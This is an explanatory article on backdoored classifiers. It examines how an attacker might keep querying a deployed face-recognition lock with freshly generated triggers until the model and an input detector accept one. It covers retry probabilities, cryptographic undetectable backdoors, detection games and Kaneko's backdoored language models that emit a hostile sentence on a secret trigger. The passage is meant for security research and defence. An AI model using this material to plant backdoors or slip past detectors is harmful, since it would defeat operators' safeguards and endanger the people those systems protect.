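# Backdoor attackers who query a deployed classifier until a trigger is accepted

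## Backdoored classifiers and the claim that an attacker can keep trying

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, for example, it might return the label "cat", "stop sign" or a person's name. Developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so it learns whatever associations those examples support.

A backdoor is an association that an attacker plants during that training. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns the target label, which the attacker chose in advance. Researchers usually measure how often a triggered input works on the first attempt. An attacker facing a real system may be able to keep trying and to change the trigger between attempts. One sentence in a 2020 paper raised the question of how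 much this helps and left it open.

### A lock with a backdoor

An attacker wants to get through an office door with a face-recognition lock by being recognised as Alice, an employee. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how such locks normally work. When an employee enrols, the system turns their photograph into a template, a list of numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person give templates close together. When someone later stands in front of the camera, the system computes a template from the new picture and opens the door if it lies within a set distance of the stored one. For most purposes here, the whole lock can be treated more simply as a classifier whose labels are the employees' names plus "stranger". The attacker's target label is then "Alice".

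To plant the backdoor, the attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of some training photographs of other people, relabels those photographs "Alice", and trains the classifier on the altered and untouched photographs together. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) describe this as the standard method in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The untouched photographs keep the lock accurate on ordinary faces, so an operator who tests it on those faces won't notice the backdoor.

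The textbook trigger is a white square, but a trigger can also be something a person wears. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper on defending face recognition, mentions makeup, hats and glasses, and Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, study triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The trigger can also be the attacker's own face. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a "master key" attack by Guo and colleagues on a system that judges whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker trained the system to report a match whenever either photograph showed a particular face. Tampering with 1% of the training data made the attack work more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on untampered inputs was 94%.

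That "more than 90%" is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) sensibly excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because classifying a photograph of Alice as "Alice" doesn't show whether the backdoor worked.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker who uses an adversarial example must find a weakness the model already has, while a backdoor is a weakness the attacker put there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US standards institute NIST, describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time.

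In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a universal adversarial perturbation (a single pattern that pushes many different images towards a wrong label) with two backdoors of their own. Light blurring cut the perturbation's success rate from 82.9% to 25.9%, and fairly heavy JPEG compression cut it to 0.4%. Both backdoors stayed above 99%. The comparison favours the backdoors, because Lee and colleagues designed them to be durable and built them from patterns that already occur in ordinary images. The two kinds of attack are also not always distinct, since *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids that need both a poisoned model and a carefully computed change to the input.

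### Where a defender can act

Suppose the company that runs the door bought its classifier from an outside supplier. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the defences the company can still use into three groups: diagnosing the model, removing the backdoor, and filtering inputs.

A model-level detector decides whether a model contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for the smallest change that will make the model assign arbitrary pictures to a given class. If a suspiciously small change makes the model identify everyone as the same person, the model probably contains a backdoor. Such searches can fail, though. When Raj and colleagues tried to identify which accessory triggered a compromised face-recognition network, the right one was among their method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute force.

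Defenders try to remove a backdoor by pruning parts of the network or retraining it on clean pictures. Results vary a great deal with the trigger. When Lee and colleagues retrained backdoored image classifiers on a small clean set, the success rate of a patch trigger fell from 99.1% to 0.7%, but the rate for a pattern blended across the whole picture stayed at 99.9%.

An input-level detector filters incoming pictures by examining each one while the system is running. STRIP, a detector that Gao and colleagues published in 2019, overlays a series of other images on each picture and checks how much the classifier's labels vary. The labels vary for an ordinary face, but a face with a strong trigger tends to be labeled "Alice" whatever is laid over it, so STRIP treats consistent labels as a sign of a trigger.

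Repeated querying does not help an attacker against a model-level detector, because the detector checks the classifier before deployment and its result does not depend on how many queries the attacker sends later. It may help against an input-level detector, or against a repaired model that still responds to some triggers.

### When an attempt counts as accepted

With a detector in place, the attacker needs two things to happen at once. The model must give the target label, and the detector must not reject the input. Xie and colleagues write this into their definition of attack success. Let *x* be the attacker's picture, *T*(*x*) the same picture with a trigger, *M* the model, *t* the target label and *D* a detector that outputs 1 for "reject" and 0 for "let through". An attempt is accepted when

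*M*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* and *D*(*T*(*x*)) = 0.

The pass rate, *q*, is the chance that a single attempt both produces the target label and gets past the detector. It can be far below the ordinary success rate. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a blended trigger produced the target label 99.9% of the time, but with the STRIP detector in front of the model, only 26.5% of triggered inputs both produced that label and got through. STRIP also blocked 5.5% of clean images.

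A figure like 26.5% is an average over many pictures, so it doesn't show whether an attacker gains by trying again. Any given picture could have roughly a one-in-four chance each time the trigger changes. Equally, a quarter of pictures could always pass and the rest never, in which case an attacker with one of the failing pictures would be rejected however many triggers they tried.

Researchers also tend to judge defences by standards that suit a single attempt. Xie and colleagues, following earlier work, call a defence successful if it pushes the attack's success rate below 20%. A defence that accepts one triggered face in six would pass, but it offers poor protection against an attacker who can try fifty times. *Low-ASR Backdoors* observes that the field's focus on attacks with very high success rates has influenced how people design and evaluate defences. Work on adversarial examples often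 sets a much stricter standard. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) counts a defence as robust on an input only if it classifies the unaltered version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a set distance. An attacker who retries falls between the two standards, because one success is enough but it must be among the inputs the attacker gets to submit.

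### The loop, and what the attacker can practise beforehand

The attack itself is short:

1. Make a trigger and add it to the picture.
2. Submit the picture to the system.
3. Read the answer. If the door opens, stop.
4. Otherwise make a different trigger and go back to step 2.

The claim that an attacker can keep trying depends on step 4. With a fixed trigger, one pattern in one place, the attacker can change the underlying photograph but not the part that activates the backdoor, and resending the same file to a deterministic detector will produce the same verdict. With generated triggers, the attacker draws or computes a new pattern each time and may also move it around the picture. The attacker has to prepare for this during training, because the model must learn to respond to the whole family of patterns.

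After deployment the attacker has query access. A query is one input sent to the system and the answer it returns. Vassilev and colleagues note that the answer may be only a label or may include the model's confidences. Access to the confidences, called score access, is more useful to the attacker. If one failed attempt returns "Alice, 31%" and the next returns "Alice, 44%", the attacker knows the second trigger came closer. With label-only access, the attacker gets no such hint and can't tell from a door that stays shut which of the two conditions failed. Paik and colleagues treat a small number of decision-only answers as the realistic case for face recognition.

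A backdoor attacker has some influence over training before the classifier is deployed. In the strongest version of the threat, the attacker supplies the model. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls the architecture, the parameters and the training, then ships the finished model to a developer with a few clean samples for validation. Xie and colleagues assume a similar supplier and state that, after handing the model over, the attacker has no say in how the victim processes or deploys it. It is not clear how often anyone plants a backdoor this way outside a laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world and list three documented targets (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service), but they don't describe a trigger in any of the three cases.

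A supplier who trained the model can keep a private copy, generate thousands of triggers, and discard any that the copy doesn't classify as "Alice". The supplier can also run published detectors against the copy. Because this attacker already knows how the original model behaves, live queries can reveal only what the operator has added or changed: which detector is running, where its threshold lies, and whether someone has pruned or retrained the model.

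Xie and colleagues tried a version of this rehearsal against their own detector by computing a trigger that would disturb it as little as possible. They scored the detector by how often it ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, and the score fell from 100% for an ordinary patch to 87% for the computed trigger. To be accepted, a trigger must also produce the target label, and the computed one did so only 73.5% of the time, down from 100%.

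Preparation can help an attacker even without a backdoor. Paik and colleagues considered an attacker who has never had access to the target lock but can buy the commercial face-comparison service it runs on. They used similarity scores from that service to construct a small set of faces that together resembled as many people as possible, then presented these to the lock. With 5 to 30 attempts and at most $100 of purchased queries, they got in up to 9.5 times as often as someone presenting ordinary strangers' faces. The absolute odds were still low. At a setting where a random stranger passes once in 10,000 tries, 30 attempts would succeed at most about 2.5% of the time, even with the largest improvement they found for that setting.

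Testing triggers on a private copy helps an attacker more when the deployed system closely resembles that copy. Lee and colleagues trained new models to imitate backdoored ones using only clean images. Training by imitation is a common way to make a smaller model. In one pair of models, four standard backdoors that worked at least 97% of the time in the original worked less than 1% of the time in the imitation. If an attacker had tested triggers for these backdoors on the original, nearly all the ones that worked there would fail on the imitation. The backdoors that Lee and colleagues designed to survive this training still worked more than 96% of the time in the same pair.

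An attacker who only slipped altered pictures into another party's training set is in a weaker position than one who supplied the classifier. This attacker knows the triggers but does not have the finished model, and can test them in advance only on a stand-in trained on similar data. Salem and colleagues showed that poisoning alone can be enough to implant generated triggers, at least in a classifier of handwritten digits. But the attacker has to use the first live queries to find out whether the poisoning worked at all, which a supplier would already know.

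### The claim from 2020

Salem and colleagues raise the idea of querying a model repeatedly when they test their generated triggers against existing defences. They report that STRIP could not cleanly separate triggered from clean inputs for some target labels. They then add, in one sentence, that because their method can produce many triggers for the same input and target label, an adversary can keep querying "with a freshly generated trigger until the model accepts it".

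The paper reports no number of attempts or success rate for the loop, and describes no experiment that ran it. The word "accepts" is also imprecise. With STRIP in place, it most naturally means that the model returns the target label and STRIP does not flag the input, since the attacker needs both. The paper opens with Apple's face unlocking as an example of what is at stake, but its experiments used digits, small pictures of objects and animals, and facial attributes such as smiling.

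The reasoning is plausible, since changing the trigger may change whether the detector catches it. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how fast the odds of at least one acceptance rise with the number of attempts. That depends on whether the attempts are independent or whether a detector that catches one trigger from a generator usually catches the others. If the detector responds to something all the triggers share, a thousand new patterns may do no better than the first. The claim also arose in a discussion of STRIP, and it may not hold for every detector, since others work on different principles. Finally, failed queries may be flagged, and enough of them could slow the attacker down or lose them the account.

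## Theory: repeated attempts and triggers that never repeat

Suppose the operator of the office door installs a detector that stops 99% of triggered pictures, and every picture that gets past it opens the door as "Alice". The attacker's pass rate, *q*, is 1%, so a single attempt will almost certainly fail. Whether a few hundred attempts will all fail depends on how their outcomes are related. In the simplest case, they are independent.

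### The odds of getting through at least once

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *q*, and the outcome of one carries no information about the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

*P*(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

At a pass rate of 1%, 69 attempts give the attacker a 50% chance of at least one success, and 299 give a 95% chance. If the system locks after five attempts, the chance is about 4.9%, nearly five times that of a single attempt, because the formula is close to *n* times *q* when that product is small.

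The average number of attempts needed, *E*, also has a simple form. The attacker always spends one attempt and, with probability 1 − *q*, has to start again, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*q*. The expected number of failures before the first success is one less, (1 − *q*)/*q*. At a pass rate of 1%, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average, 99 of them failures. This average is higher than the 69 attempts that give even odds because a minority of attackers have very long runs of failures. An attacker who could lose an account over flagged queries will care more about the number of failures than about the eventual success.

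| Pass rate per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance within five attempts | Expected failures before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 67% | 4 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 4.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 0.5% | 999 |

Xie and colleagues call a defence successful at the level in the top row. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a defence that only just met that standard would probably get a trigger accepted within five tries. The lower rows show that if a detector lets through a tenth as many triggers, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. When the pass rate is low, halving it protects an operator about as much as halving the number of attempts allowed.

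### When failures come together

All of this assumes that every attempt has the same chance. Suppose instead that half of all images pass 2% of the time, with a fresh trigger each time, and the other half never pass. The average pass rate is still 1%, and a researcher who tests each image once will get the same result as before. But an attacker who keeps retrying with one image now succeeds with probability

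½ × (1 − 0.98ⁿ),

which can never exceed 50%. After 69 attempts it is 38% instead of 50%, and after 299 it is 49.9% instead of 95%. After five attempts, however, it is 4.8% instead of 4.9%, so an experiment that allowed only a handful of retries would hardly notice the difference.

For a given average success rate, differences between images can only reduce the chance that repeated attempts on one image will succeed, so the simple formula gives an upper bound for an attacker who sticks to one image and learns nothing along the way. An attacker can do better by switching images. In the half-and-half example, 100 failures in a row raise the probability that the image is hopeless from 50% to 88%, and the chance that the next attempt works falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Switching to another image restores the original 1%, and an attacker who used a new image for every attempt would again need 299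 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

That escape depends on what causes the failures. One possible cause is the host image, the picture to which the attacker adds the trigger. STRIP blends each incoming image with others, so its result may depend on the host image as well as the trigger. It might then flag some host images almost regardless of the trigger. At a door, the attacker can take another photograph, but this won't help if the problem is the attacker's own face.

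The generator can also make failures correlated across attempts. If it always produces patches of the same size with the same sharp edges, a detector that looks for such patches will find them regardless of their position or pattern. Changing the host image would not prevent this, so the attacker would need a generator whose triggers vary in the property the detector measures.

The attacker's position is worst when the detector responds to something that every working trigger has in common. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) calls the rule that a backdoored model uses to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones the "verifier". Kaneko argues that blocking individual triggers fails against an attacker who can generate new ones, so an effective defence has to recover the verifier itself. A defender who did so could reject every trigger the attacker will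 ever make, and the attacker's failures would then be perfectly correlated.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can build each new trigger from the one that came closest to being accepted. The pass rate then rises during the attack, so a formula that uses the starting rate will underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to send many fresh triggers on each of many images and count the images for which the classifier accepted at least one.

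### Sending the same input again

So far the attacker has changed the trigger before each attempt, but some defences make that unnecessary. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sends the same input over and over until the classifier gets it wrong once. The paper calls the resulting weakness the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something after being refused. The attacker needs only the label from each query and does no optimisation. The threat is realistic where queries are cheap and carry little risk.

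Sending the same image repeatedly helps an attacker against defences that draw fresh random numbers for every query. If such a defence classifies a particular image correctly 90% of the time, it will get that image right 20 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the operator instead draws the random numbers once and reuses them for every query, there is a 10% chance that the draw is bad for that image and the first attempt succeeds. Otherwise the classifier gives the right answer however often the attacker sends the image.

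More generally, let *p* be the probability that the randomised defence is right on a given image. It survives *N* submissions with probability *p*ᴺ, which is at most *p*. A deterministic defence is either always or never right on that image, so its accuracy is the same after *N* submissions as after one. Both versions have the same expected accuracy on the first attempt, so the deterministic one has at least as high an expected accuracy after many. Lucas and colleagues write the inequality for an individual input, but it holds only in expectation. If the fixed draw is bad for an image, the deterministic version is wrong from the first submission, while the randomised one may survive for a while.

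They tested the idea on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. To estimate how often the defence would misclassify each image, they shuffled the results into groups and took the majority within each group as one prediction. The accuracy of the deterministic version, which used the same noise every time, stayed flat as the number of attempts grew, while the accuracy of the randomised version fell below it. This happened at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies that the designers of the defence used. Larger groups did make the predictions less variable, which leaves a persistent attacker less to exploit.

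Fixed noise helps a different kind of attacker. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model to try to remove any adversarial change. Lucas and colleagues attacked it with a standard method that adjusts the image step by step to cause an error. DiffPure still classified 88% of images correctly with fresh noise, but only 67% with the same noise every time.

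They stress that most of the protection survived without randomness, but a loss of 21 percentage points is substantial. They also found that alternating between two noise patterns raised the figure to 83%, and that cycling through three worked as well as fresh noise. An operator might therefore get most of the benefits of both fresh and fixed noise, since someone who resends one image to a system with three noise patterns can get at most three different answers. They also acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness makes it harder to search for an adversarial example through queries. Fresh randomness seems to help an attacker who only repeats an input and to hinder one who tries to improve it.

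Lucas and colleagues didn't test backdoors or detectors, so extending their argument to them is an inference. The argument requires only that the same input can get different verdicts at different times. If an input-level detector draws new random material for each query, as STRIP would if it picked new overlay images every time, an attacker with a fixed trigger can keep resubmitting the same file in the hope that it is eventually accepted. Generated triggers are then convenient but not necessary. If the detector is deterministic, resubmitting the same file is useless and the attacker has to change something. Generated triggers would matter most in this case.

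How much an attacker gains by resubmitting a picture would depend on how close the picture is to the detector's threshold. Repeated attempts will soon get a picture past a randomised detector that rejects it nine times in ten, but not if the detector rejects it 999,999 times in a million. Even a deterministic detector may give different results for the same scene at a real door, because two shots of that scene never produce exactly the same picture.

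### Triggers that carry signatures

An observer who collects enough generated triggers may be able to work out how to make more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs a backdoor that makes this impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company then sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

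The construction uses digital signatures. A signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. The signer can use the secret key to sign any message, and anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature belongs to that message. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing.

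To build the backdoor, the company treats each input as three parts: the main content *w*, one bit *y* that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a space *s* that can hold a signature. If *M* is the original classifier, the backdoored version *M*′ works as follows:

- if *s* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), *M*′ gives the answer encoded by *y*;
- otherwise, *M*′ gives the same answer as *M*.

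To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs (*w*, *y*) and writes *y* and the signature into their places in the input. With a *k*-bit signature, this changes at most *k* + 1 bits. Because the signature depends on *w*, each application needs its own trigger, and a signature copied from another application won't work.

Varying the trigger from input to input isn't enough to stop other people from using a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor that uses a simple checksum. It divides the input into blocks and fires when the number of non-negative values in every block is odd or even, as a secret list specifies for that block. The changes needed to satisfy the checksum differ between inputs, so no single pattern reveals the backdoor. But anyone who inspects the network, or sees enough triggered inputs, can learn the list and use the backdoor. Replacing the checksum with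 a signature prevents this.

They call the resulting property non-replicability, and define it by comparing two adversaries. Both have the model, but only one can request triggered versions of inputs of their choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if these requests give that adversary no more than a negligible advantage in producing a new input that exploits the model. In the proof, if the new input carries a valid new signature, the adversary has forged one, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. If it carries none, the triggered examples were unnecessary, because an adversary without them could have generated a new pair of keys, put the new verification key in the model, made their own examples and found the same input.

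The construction also defeats a defender who can only query the model. *M* and *M*′ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. No efficient algorithm can therefore tell the two models apart by queries alone. Even given a full description of *M*′, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the two disagree.

These results assume that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also assume that the defender has limited computing power and that inputs have room for a signature. The attacker must also be able to build the signature verification step into the model. A model supplier can do this, but someone who can only add altered pictures to the training set cannot.

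Someone with the verification key can still recognise triggered inputs because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the key is enough to detect valid signatures. The key has to be inside the model for the backdoor to work, so an operator who found it could run the same check on each incoming input and reject those that pass. Retrying with a new, unforgeable signature would not help the attacker, because the filter would reject every input with the valid signature that the backdoor requires.

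The key may not be hard to find. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the verification logic remains explicit in the model's weights and is easy to find by inspection. Ordinary retraining is less likely to help than inspection, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of the construction survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

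A defender without the key might still interfere with the trigger. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a backdoor for image classifiers that fires when the least significant bits of the pixels contain a message and its signature. A valid signature reduced accuracy from 92% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80% to 1% on ImageNet, but if a single pixel was wrong, the backdoor didn't fire. They assume that the attacker's image reaches the model unprocessed. Any service that compresses or resizes uploads would probably destroy the signature, and a camera at a door would never reproduce it.

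The check also takes time, and an operator might notice the delay. With one long signature scheme, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification by a small network.

Goldwasser and colleagues anticipated the trigger's fragility and suggested that error-correcting codes could make it tolerate some noise. They also proposed a defence that averages the model's output over random changes to the input. The defence works only if these changes are much larger than the one the trigger makes, so an attacker who knows their size can prepare a larger trigger.

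### Hiding the backdoor as well as the key

The same 2022 paper contains a second construction, whose backdoor is undetectable even under full inspection of the model. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, and no efficient algorithm can detect the tampering unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. However, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to every input, so an observer who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the vector and then use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both undetectable under full inspection and impossible to replicate.

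One answer uses obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that it still works but its code reveals nothing useful. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), a hidden value switches on the backdoor, and a signature prevents anyone who has seen the value once from making new triggers. This non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, because otherwise anyone who inspected the network could read the secret key. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the required obfuscation as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that even the honest models in this approach must contain obfuscated circuits, so the guarantee doesn't cover normally trained networks.

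Recent work on more realistic networks has mainly made the backdoor harder to find. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the 2022 result for fully inspected models covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that its inventors didn't test it on any real architecture. Bogdanov and colleagues extend the guarantee to deep networks, provided the first layer is a fixed random matrix, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Their backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a test with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart.

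Unlike the backdoor at the office door, theirs is meant to make two distant inputs produce almost the same output. It is activated by adding one secret vector to any input, so its trigger is fixed in the sense used here. They criticise one of the 2022 constructions for fully inspected models, arguing that someone without the secret can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Such a backdoor would give its owner no special power, however well hidden it was.

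### A detection game with a single attempt

Much of the cryptographic work asks whether a defender can find a backdoor by studying the model. An input-level detector has an easier job, because it also has the suspicious input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse that job as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some agreed class of functions.
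2. Chance draws one input from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and an ordinary random input, or *f*\* and the trigger. The defender has a complete description of the function and can label as many random inputs with it as needed.
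5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting the ordinary pair or rejecting the backdoored one.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. They could even start with a strange function and "backdoor" it by making it normal, so nothing about the final function would look suspicious.

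If computing power is unlimited, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class. This measures the class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this condition means the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 1,000.

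The defender's winning strategy catches smaller backdoors more easily. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, using few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones. The defender then learns a new function from these labels and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the samples will nearly always show only the original behaviour.

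That strategy can take impractically long. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also show that defence can be easier than learning. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defender only has to follow the input down the tree and reject it if the path is unusually long. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit deep in the tree, where few ordinary inputs end up.

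The class of all circuits of reasonable size is at the other extreme. If the obfuscation described above is possible, an attacker can hide the special case so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing at random, so the attacker does not need to retry.

In the game, the defender judges one input once, and the attacker neither sees the verdict nor submits another input. A detector that does well in the game still gives some protection against repeated attempts, though Christiano and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Suppose a detector loses the game with probability at most δ. Half the rounds contain a trigger, so it misses a trigger with probability at most 2δ. If *n* triggers are drawn at random, and the attacker then builds one function that responds to all of them within the rules, at least one gets past the detector with probability at most 2*n*δ.

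This bound holds even if the failures are correlated. If δ is one in a million, the chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds is at most 0.02%. If δ is 1%, the bound reaches 100% at 50 attempts and no longer guarantees anything. Triggers that the attacker tries on a private copy of the model and detector also count towards *n*, so a supplier who tests thousands of candidates this way could make the bound useless before querying the deployed classifier.

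A random trigger is also a poor model of one the attacker designs, such as a white square added to a face. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which defines a related game, notes that the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' version chooses the distribution, which makes the defender's job harder, but has no influence over the trigger, which makes it easier. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, and they acknowledge that the inputs on which such a system misbehaves might not be random.

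### Learning the rule, or making it irrelevant

Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't create a backdoor whose rule is easy to plant but infeasible to learn. If poisoning plants a rule, the training algorithm has learned that rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples, triggered and untriggered, could run the same algorithm and learn the rule too. The argument doesn't apply to signature backdoors, because the attacker writes the signature check directly into the model.

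Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to print a fixed hostile sentence whenever a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. In the easy version, the rule depended on one secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same amount of data recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance on new lists, although the models had largely memorised their training examples. Memorisation alone would be useless for the retry loop, which requires a model that responds to triggers it has never seen.

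This argument assumes that the defender can inspect the model and has plenty of correctly labelled triggers, though the triggers may be harder to get. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely trigger words. This worked as well as knowing the true labels when the backdoor required one or two particular strings, but when it required ten together, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples. An attacker who retries many times could make the defender's task easier by supplying more triggered inputs to learn from. But the defender would first have to identify those inputs, and the proof assumes that the examples are representative of the triggers in use.

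A defender may not need to recognise triggers at all. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, but gives wrong answers for a minority of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each input looks random, so a fault tied to the particular pair *x* and *y* is no more likely to appear than any other. Repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

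The paper applies this idea to machine-learning models and lets the attacker choose the input, as an attacker at a real door would. One version of the defence produces a complete clean model. It can fail by chance only when the defender builds the model, and retrying doesn't produce a new random draw. Another version needs less computation and corrects one answer at a time with fresh randomness, so repeated queries give the attacker more chances. If each query has a failure probability of at most δ, the attacker succeeds within *n* queries with probability at most *n*δ, and the defender can reduce δ by doing more computation per query. The proofs cover only tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical forms, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Face recognition is not known to be one of these tasks.

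## Experiments with generated triggers against detectors built for a fixed one

Two research groups built backdoors with generated triggers in 2020 and tested them against existing defences. Both altered each test picture and checked whether the classifier gave the target label. Their results show how often a trigger works on the first attempt, but not whether a second trigger would succeed on a picture where the first had failed.

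### Three ways to make a trigger

Salem and colleagues wanted a classifier that would respond to many patterns in many places. In their simplest method, Random Backdoor, the attacker fills a small square with random pixel values and pastes it into one of a few preset places (four in most experiments). Each training picture that carries a trigger gets a new square, so the classifier learns to respond to such squares in general. The attacker only needs to be able to add altered pictures to the training data.

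The second method uses a backdoor generating network, or BaN, a small neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a trigger. The attacker trains it together with the classifier, repeating four steps:

1. The classifier labels ordinary pictures, and the attacker measures its error.
2. The generator makes a batch of triggers from fresh random numbers, and the attacker pastes them onto pictures.
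3. The classifier labels the triggered pictures, and the attacker measures how far its answers are from the target label.
4. The attacker adjusts the classifier to reduce both errors and the generator to reduce the second.

Nothing in these steps rewards variety, and on handwritten digits the generator produced triggers that looked almost identical. Salem and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer that randomly switches off parts of the output. The triggers then differed clearly and still worked every time. Without that layer, an attacker would be trying practically the same trigger in each new file.

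The third method, the conditional generator (c-BaN), also takes the target label as an input. With the first two methods, an attacker who wants several target labels has to reserve separate locations in the picture for each, because the trigger's position determines the label. The conditional generator makes patterns specific to each label, so a trigger for any label can go in any of the locations.

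Salem and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA classifier sorted faces into eight groups by makeup, smiling and whether the mouth was slightly open, not by identity. Even the clean version was right only about 70% of the time. All three methods had attack success rates close to 100% on every dataset, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's.

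The attack and ordinary accuracy were as good with 8 or 16 possible trigger locations as with four, but both got much worse when the trigger could appear anywhere. On the digits, a square of 5 × 5 pixels worked every time, while smaller ones were less reliable.

Generated triggers also required tampering with far more of the training data. On the digits, the conditional generator needed triggers in 30% of the data to work perfectly, and its success rate fell at 20% and 10%. For a fixed trigger, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, found that 1% could be enough. Salem and colleagues reduced the share to about 10% by training the generator in advance. They trained it on CIFAR-10, converted its coloured triggers to grey and used them to poison the digits, again with a 100% success rate. Training the generator in advance also lets an attacker use the method without controlling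 the classifier's training. But someone who checks the training data is much more likely to notice odd squares and wrong labels in a tenth of the pictures than in a hundredth.

### Detectors that inspect the model

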